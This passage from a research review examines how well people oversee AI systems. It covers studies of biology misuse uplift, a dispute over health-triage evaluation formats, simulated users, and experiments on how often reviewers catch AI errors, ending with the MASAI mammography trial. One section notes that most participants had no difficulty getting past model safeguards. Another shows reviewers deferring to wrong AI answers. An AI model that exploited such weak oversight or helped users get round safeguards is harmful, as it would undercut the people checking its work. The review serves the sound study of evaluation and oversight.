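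In a conversation, the model's accuracy, *a*, depends partly on the user, although the joint-accuracy formula treats it as given. A user can lower *a* before there is any output to review, and a test of how well people catch errors would not measure this effect.

The models still helped far more than they hurt. In the answer-first version, workers corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. These rates are like the catch rate and the false override rate, with the roles of person and model reversed. If the rates held for everyone, using the chatbot would raise the accuracy of anyone who was right less than about 84% of the time without it.

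ChatBench is limited because its workers were answering someone else's questions for small sums, and because multiple-choice questions are unlike most of what people ask chatbots to do. A newer model may also be better at detecting incomplete questions, so the exact gaps it measured are probably out of date.

### Two biology studies that seem to disagree

AI companies and governments use similar comparisons to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Two February 2026 studies of novices appear to have opposite results.

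*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants either could use several leading models from mid-2025 or had only the internet. Ten people alternated between the two conditions, and the other 47 stayed in one.

Novices with models were roughly three and a half times as accurate as the controls, a large gain from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline claim that they were 4.16 times as accurate is based on an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. On three of the four task sets with an expert score, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

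Models alone often did even better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, models scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so many novices were probably rejecting good answers or failing to get them. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, the researchers stopped using this test early because a few participants had found questions from it online.

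Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on five tasks without instruction from staff. Seventy-seven of the novices could use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before the random assignment. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a workflow of three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five without them (6.6%).

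The trial had no model-alone condition, because a chatbot cannot do laboratory work by itself. Benchmark scores are the nearest substitute, and they had suggested that models would be very useful. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so the lack of a significant difference in the main outcome is weak evidence that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a true tripling.

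Other people had also expected more success. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and 47 experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rates were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group.

The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who completed the step was also higher in the model group. Pooling the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

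### How both results can be true

Low statistical power explains only part of the difference. If the models had raised the odds of success in the laboratory by the computer study's central estimate, about 23% of the model group would have completed the workflow. That is above the trial's 95% confidence interval, which extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17%. An effect at the low end of the computer study's range would fall within the interval.

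The results differ partly because the studies defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored answers one by one, while the laboratory trial required people to complete three difficult tasks. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks. If a model raises each chance to 45%, the chance of completing all three rises only from 6.4% to 9.1%. A trial of 153 people would probably be too small to detect that increase.

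Laboratory work also involves skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. It's less clear that low use of the models explains the result. Although 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, participants who uploaded more images or exchanged more text with the models did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

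METR notes that a trial measures what a model can do together with how well participants use it. The trial may therefore underestimate what people could achieve with more practice, or with tools that other developers later build on the same model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial and found that the models' mistakes mattered more than the original analysis suggested. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer, before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

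But many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. The 12 who succeeded make up 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice at this stage. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

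### Later uplift studies

Most of the later evidence comes from people with more training. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Anthropic tested this kind of user in a trial of a version of Claude Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol. The grading scheme had 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The 12 biologists who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. In five runs without a biologist, the model averaged 4.0. The model clearly helped the experts, but there is no sign that they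 improved on what it could do alone.

Anthropic has since tested teams of experts with Claude Mythos 5.2, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the company's November 2026 report in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These time estimates are also weaker evidence of uplift than a comparison with a control group, because graders have to guess how the team would have done without the model.

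Large gains for novices have so far been easier to find in written work. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

### The dispute over health triage

The format of a test can also change the score a model gets on its own. In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues found that when models had to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, their scores differed from those of people using them by 21 points on average. When the models could write freely, the difference fell to 10 points.

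In health care, a similar effect led to a dispute about safety. Ramaswamy and others reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera replied in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test was too much like an exam. The system had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally have asked a question first.

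Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five other models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time when given exam-style instructions. Their accuracy rose modestly, to 70.1%, when the messages were written like a patient's and the models could answer freely.

The effect was much larger in a severe asthma case. The researchers kept the clinical details the same and changed only whether the model had to answer with a letter. The table shows how many of 25 answers each model got right.

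| Model | Forced to choose a letter | Free to write an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

The GPT and Gemini models looked dangerous on the letter test, but when they could write freely, they consistently and correctly told the patient to seek emergency care.

The title of the reply overstates its evidence. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's exact prompts for two emergencies, GPT-5.2 was right on all 16 versions of each case, but Claude Opus 4.6 was right on only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the diabetic emergency versions. Removing the exam instructions helped some models and hurt others. The researchers also did not test ChatGPT Health, the product that the original study had criticized, because they could not get access to it in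 their region.

The dispute shows that a figure such as 51.6% depends on the test format as well as the product, but not that ChatGPT Health is safe. Neither test involved patients, so neither could measure how many people would describe their symptoms well enough to get the right advice, or how many would follow it.

### Simulated users

Language models wrote even the patient-like messages in the reply, under a clinician's direction, and each conversation consisted of a single message. Many researchers go further and use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person over a whole conversation. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but a simulated user may not reproduce the omissions and misunderstandings that the test is supposed to measure.

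Chang and colleagues could check this against real conversations. They told GPT-4o to act as a user with a ChatBench question to answer. The simulator greatly overestimated how well people would do because it could not reproduce their mistakes. Its results correlated with those of real users at 0.41 when it talked to GPT-4o and 0.39 when it talked to Llama. The models' scores without a user correlated more strongly with real users' results, at 0.49 and 0.61 respectively.

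The researchers then trained the simulator on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65, a clear improvement, although for Llama the simulator was only slightly better than using the model's own score. The training also required the human data that simulation is meant to replace.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the AI agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. The people were acting out assigned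 roles, so they may have differed from customers with their own money at stake.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that tests with simulated users overestimated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Switching the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount, and may miss problems that affect some groups more than others.

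### When a model-only score overstates or understates risk

If people get less out of a model than it can do alone, its score when tested alone will understate the risk of mistakes and overstate the risk of misuse. This is because a high score is reassuring when the concern is wrong answers, as it might be for a hospital, but alarming when a government is worried about biological weapons.

A model-only score can understate the risk of mistakes. In mathematics, for example, GPT-4o did worse with users' questions than with the benchmark's. A model-only score can also overstate the risk, either because users catch some of the errors or because the test prevents the model from answering as it normally would. These are reasons to test the model with the people who will use it and to show them its answers in the form they will normally see.

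For misuse, a benchmark is most likely to overstate the risk when success takes physical skill or when the user cannot recognize bad advice. It may understate the risk when people can combine several models, keep trying after a failure or get around safeguards. In one task set used by Zhang and colleagues, a model that refused to answer scored zero. But 89.6% of their participants with model access gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, so a low score caused by refusals could understate the risk.

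The average score of people using a model can also understate the risk of misuse. On several of the biology tests, novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer, and a determined person could learn to do that. Evaluators concerned with misuse should therefore consider both the model-alone score and the score of people using the model, and give more weight to the higher score. The model-alone score is also more relevant if the model will act without anyone checking its work, provided the test gives it the same tools and instructions it will have in use.

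## Laboratory experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Across 106 experiments, people working with an AI system did better on average than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Its search covered 5,126 papers, looking for experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers that qualified appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 effect sizes.

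The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. The table shows how they compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

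| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as "bleed" or "no bleed." In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance.

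Results differ most by whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. One study in the collection used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks, and gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. On images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone.

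The joint-accuracy formula can be used with these figures to work out limits on how participants changed the AI's answers. In 100 bird images, the AI alone made 27 errors and people working with it made only 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, a catch rate of at least 63%. In 100 hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31, so people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

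Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The arrangement may also matter, because in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. That person loses little by ignoring a weaker AI, but gets the full benefit of a stronger one only by deferring to it. As models improve, AI alone will outperform people working alone on more tasks, and on those tasks human review lowers accuracy on average.

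The average is a poor guide to any single arrangement because about 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments. The factors in the table explain only part of those differences.

### Newer pooled evidence

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older programs that classify or predict, and there was some reason to hope the losses would disappear with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

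The losses also appear in a much larger collection of experiments with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results as new studies appear. Its October 2026 release covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People with generative AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gap of 0.35 is somewhat worse than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that the losses have grown.

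Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, so most of the newer experiments cannot show whether people made the AI's work better or worse. Vaccaro said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organizations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work, and this missing comparison may partly explain why.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, measured against both people alone and the better of people or AI alone. The 2024 collection had only three experiments in which the researchers divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. The newer result is only a correlation, and the automated method may have made mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

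The gain over people working alone is smaller in creative work. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled 21 comparisons and found that people using generative AI produced ideas that scored 0.27 higher for creativity.

None of these pooled figures is a catch rate. Experiments in which the researchers control when the AI is wrong can measure one directly.

### A heart-sound program that stopped working

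In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave 48 participants a program that got steadily worse and had them classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

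The researchers told participants that the program had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the program's answer before giving their own. The other half gave an answer first and could revise it after seeing the program's.

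In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, nine percentage points less than the program they were supervising. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have rejected almost 10% of its right answers. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar pattern in earlier research on automated diagnosis, in which people rely more on a more reliable system, but not by as much as its reliability warrants.

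In the last block, participants were right 58% of the time. Because the program was wrong on every recording and there were only two possible answers, this means they caught 58% of its errors and missed the other 42%.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported that the program had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18. A person can evidently correct many single errors without concluding that the system is broken. In a hospital, this would matter for oversight of the system as a whole, because a doctor who overrides bad answers one at a time may never report the fault.

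### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most people could check the study's puzzles for themselves, so they had less excuse for deferring to a program than a doctor listening for heart murmurs, which are hard to hear.

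Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each of seven questions. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification in both cases. Participants were free to ignore it.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 46% of the questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71% correctly when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access were also more confident than those without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

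Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender," meaning a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. The table shows what people did across the three experiments when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The middle column is the catch rate.

| Condition | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it and answered correctly | Rejected it but still answered wrongly |
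|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| 30-second limit | 80.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Pay and feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |

With a limit of 30 seconds per question, people rejected 20% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with about 27% across all conditions. When they did reject one, they still answered wrongly more than two-thirds of the time, though running out of time also counted as a wrong answer. A reviewer in a hurry may notice that something is wrong and still fail to fix it.

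These catch rates apply only to people who chose to ask the chatbot, and they may have been the least able to solve the puzzle alone. The comparison with people who had no chatbot avoids this problem and also shows that the wrong answers did harm. The errors were chosen to be tempting, so other errors may be easier to spot.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work to managers as evidence for a third mode of thought, besides intuition and deliberation, but the results can be explained without one. Participants had little reason to expect a well-known chatbot to fail half the time on short puzzles, as the experiment made it do, so trusting it may have been reasonable. But a reviewer who trusts a faulty system for the same reason will still miss its errors.

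### Explanations

Explanations made no significant difference to the combined result in the 2024 meta-analysis, although an explanation could help reviewers by showing them where the AI went wrong.

This average may combine two opposite effects. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When people had both explanations and this feedback, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). When people had explanations without feedback, the pair did worse (g = −0.31). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

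Feedback could have this effect because it lets people learn which explanations often accompany errors. Someone who never learns the outcome can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. But the favorable result is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No experiment in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so some other feature of the studies that gave feedback could explain the result.

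*AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its answers. This could happen even if the explanations didn't help people find errors, because when an AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to accept its answers will raise their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* had already found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. In the cognitive surrender experiments, the chatbot justified its wrong answers too, and most people who consulted it accepted those answers.

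*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance under two conditions. Using the explanation has to be easier than doing the task unaided, and people need a real incentive to look for mistakes. A head-scan program that outlines a suspected bleed meets the first condition, because a radiologist can check the outlined area. When the program detects no bleed, it has nothing to outline, and the radiologist has to search the whole scan to check the result. Explanations of this kind may therefore help radiologists catch false alarms but do little to help them catch missed bleeds.

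### Confidence displays

An AI system can display a confidence level with each answer to help people decide which answers to check more carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of these displays either.

The meta-analysis pools good confidence displays with bad ones, so it does not show whether people would benefit from a display that was good at picking out errors. A display is useful only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and the READY tests showed that systems of almost equal accuracy differ in whether their confidence drops when they are wrong. Schlicker and colleagues and Shaw and Nave both suggest showing people how uncertain the AI is, but neither team tested it.

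Telling people only a program's overall accuracy can be worse than giving them no figure. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had read that the program was 96% accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues think this may have led them to doubt their own judgment when they should have doubted the program. The figure came from validation and didn't measure how the program was performing on the recordings in front of them.

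### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's cannot be influenced by it on their first look. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help participants reject wrong answers. But in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

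The difference is about one recording in ten. With 24 people in each group, a gap that size in a single block could easily be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

It also shows how the method can fail. In the last block, people judged each recording and then saw the program's answer, which disagreed with every correct judgment and agreed with every wrong one. Their first answers were about as accurate as in earlier blocks, so the loss in accuracy came from people giving up right answers. They were not sure enough of those answers to keep them. Their confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, whereas their trust in the program did not fall significantly until the fourth.

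Berger and colleagues report that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgments statistically, without letting the person revise. A hospital could similarly record the radiologist's first reading and, if the program disagrees, send both readings to a second radiologist who isn't told which is the program's. That would take more staff time. Judging a case before seeing the program's answer may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, but a one-session experiment can't measure this benefit.

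### Training, warnings and experience

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an experiment from 2023, participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells, which they could do almost perfectly alone. With advice from a biased AI, they made errors on the one type of pattern it got wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, from April 2026, found that people adopted less of the AI's bias when they were told it could make mistakes. Its participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, so it is unclear how much a warning would help doctors, who presumably already know that programs make mistakes.

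Long experience of the task offers some protection against AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the share fell from 82% to 46%, so even they rated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

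Experience made no difference in the heart-sound study, though with only 11 experienced doctors it could have missed a moderate effect.

Practice with an AI can also make people worse at catching its errors. Spatola reports that in his own research, systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time and made them less able to detect even obvious errors later. A training course in which the AI is always right could have the same effect, so it would be better to include errors and show trainees the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues found some support for this in three studies that had published the results of every trial. Participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had useful signals to learn from.

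### Incentives and feedback

In the third cognitive surrender experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and got immediate feedback on their answers. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. Pay and feedback therefore made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

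However, pay and feedback did not appear to reduce the harm from wrong advice. On a question without the chatbot, people given pay and feedback were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the control group. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, these figures fell to 45.5% and 31%, drops of about 19 and 12 points. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the difference between the two drops may be noise.

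Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show whether pay, feedback or both helped. The distinction matters because employers can pay for accuracy at once, whereas feedback requires someone to find out the right answer. A radiologist may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a patient had a bleed after all. Each participant also saw only about three wrong answers, so feedback might have a larger effect over a longer period.

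Paying people for accuracy does not guarantee that they will use advice well. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid participants a bonus that was highest, on average, if they reported their true estimates. The participants still made worse predictions than the algorithm, even though they could see its predictions.

### Errors that reviewers add

Green and Chen studied risk assessments, programs that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. They built one from the records of 47,141 released defendants. It used age, type of offense and criminal history, and left out race, as is common practice. Each of 554 online workers read short profiles of 25 defendants, which included race, and estimated each defendant's risk. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw the program's estimates.

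According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, participants who saw the program's risk estimate were more accurate than those who did not, and wrongly predicted trouble less often for both black and white defendants. But when the estimate was higher than their own, it raised their predictions 25.9% more for black defendants than for white ones. They were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the program did when the defendant was black.

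A test of the program alone would have missed this additional bias, because it arose in how people responded to the program's estimates. The estimates were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often defendants broke the terms of their release. The participants could not easily have corrected themselves, because those who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse.

A second experiment suggests that the problem occurs across different screen designs. Later in 2019, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting the estimates, for loan applications as well as pretrial release. Almost all of them improved accuracy, but none got people to rely on the program more when it was right than when it was wrong, and none removed the racial bias. The participants in both experiments were members of the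 public, and judges may behave differently.

Reviewers can also treat the same recommendation differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8; in the lenient version, one was correct and the fair grade was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an AI had. They then gave their own grade.

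For the harsh grade, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade when they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 points when they thought it came from an AI, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. For the lenient grade, the label made no significant difference.

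A student whose work deserves an 8 would therefore lose slightly more from a harsh AI than from an equally harsh teacher when a human reviews the grade in both cases. This label effect is small compared with the error the teachers left uncorrected under either label. They could have found the fair grade by counting the correct answers, but on average they corrected about half of the error in the proposed grade at most.

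Goulas and colleagues argue that the teachers let the harsh AI grade stand because they thought the AI more able and more responsible. This explanation is less secure than the main result, because the teachers answered the questions about ability only after grading, and the paper also reports that they rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions. The effect appeared only among teachers who were confident with technology, though the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that they differ from less confident teachers. Even so, employers should not assume that the staff who are keenest on AI will be its best reviewers.

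### What laboratory tasks cannot show about practice

Experiments like these are good for isolating the effect of a single change, such as a label or a time limit, but much less useful for predicting how many errors a reviewer will catch at work.

One reason is that the errors were unusually common. The chatbot in the cognitive surrender experiments was wrong half the time, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases after the opening run. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a reviewer of a very accurate system might catch fewer than participants did. But participants also had fewer ways to check the AI's output. A doctor who doubts a program's reading of a heart sound can examine the patient, order an ultrasound or ask a colleague, while participants had only headphones and a laptop. These differences affect the catch rate in opposite directions,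 and the experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

Most experiments are also too short to show how people adapt. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study in the 2024 collection had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. After six months with the same program, radiologists might have learned which scans it gets wrong, or they might have stopped checking for its mistakes.

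The researchers also chose how people and the AI would work together. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the arrangements in the experiments they collected may not resemble those that organizations use. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and then decided, which leaves out most of the ways to divide a task. Participants also rarely had other work waiting, a manager who wanted faster approvals, or any doubt about whether they were allowed to overrule the system.

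Finally, a better score on a task may not lead to a better outcome. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits from combining people and AI. But they usually measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients. If a program helps a radiologist find more small bleeds, patients benefit only if some of those bleeds needed treatment and the hospital would otherwise have found them too late.

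## Trials and before-and-after studies in hospitals and clinics

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested the use of an AI program to decide whether one or two radiologists read each breast scan. It followed more than 100,000 women for at least two years, so it can show what happened to patients as well as how well radiologists read the scans. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps doctors read images is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. A much-discussed warning that doctors may lose skill by working with AI also comes from colonoscopy.

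### How MASAI divided the work

European breast screening programs usually have two radiologists read every scan, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. This takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Most second readings find no cancer, since screening detects it in only about five women per thousand.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe their alternative, in which a program called Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads the scans that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. In the full trial, 7.2% of scans scored 10. The score works like the confidence threshold in READY, except that a radiologist reads even the scans with the lowest scores.

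The radiologist saw the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist read the scan once before turning the marks on. About 1% of scans carried an extra flag for very high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall the women with this flag for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When the program failed to score a scan, the hospital used its usual procedure.

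In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, and the second could see the first's assessment. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two colleagues. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

### What the trial found

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). A false positive is a woman the radiologists recalled who did not have cancer.

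| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in detection is 9% to 51%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

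The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These include cancers that radiologists missed, and they tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, given the savings in work, so the trial shows that the new arrangement was not much worse on this measure and may have been better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases," which is right about the count but omits that the difference in interval cancers could be due to chance.

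Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group. This difference is statistically significant but easy to overrate, because finding more cancers at screening raises the share even if none of them would have appeared before the next screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found between screenings (interval cancers). If its rate of interval cancers had matched the comparison group's, its share would still have been about 78%.

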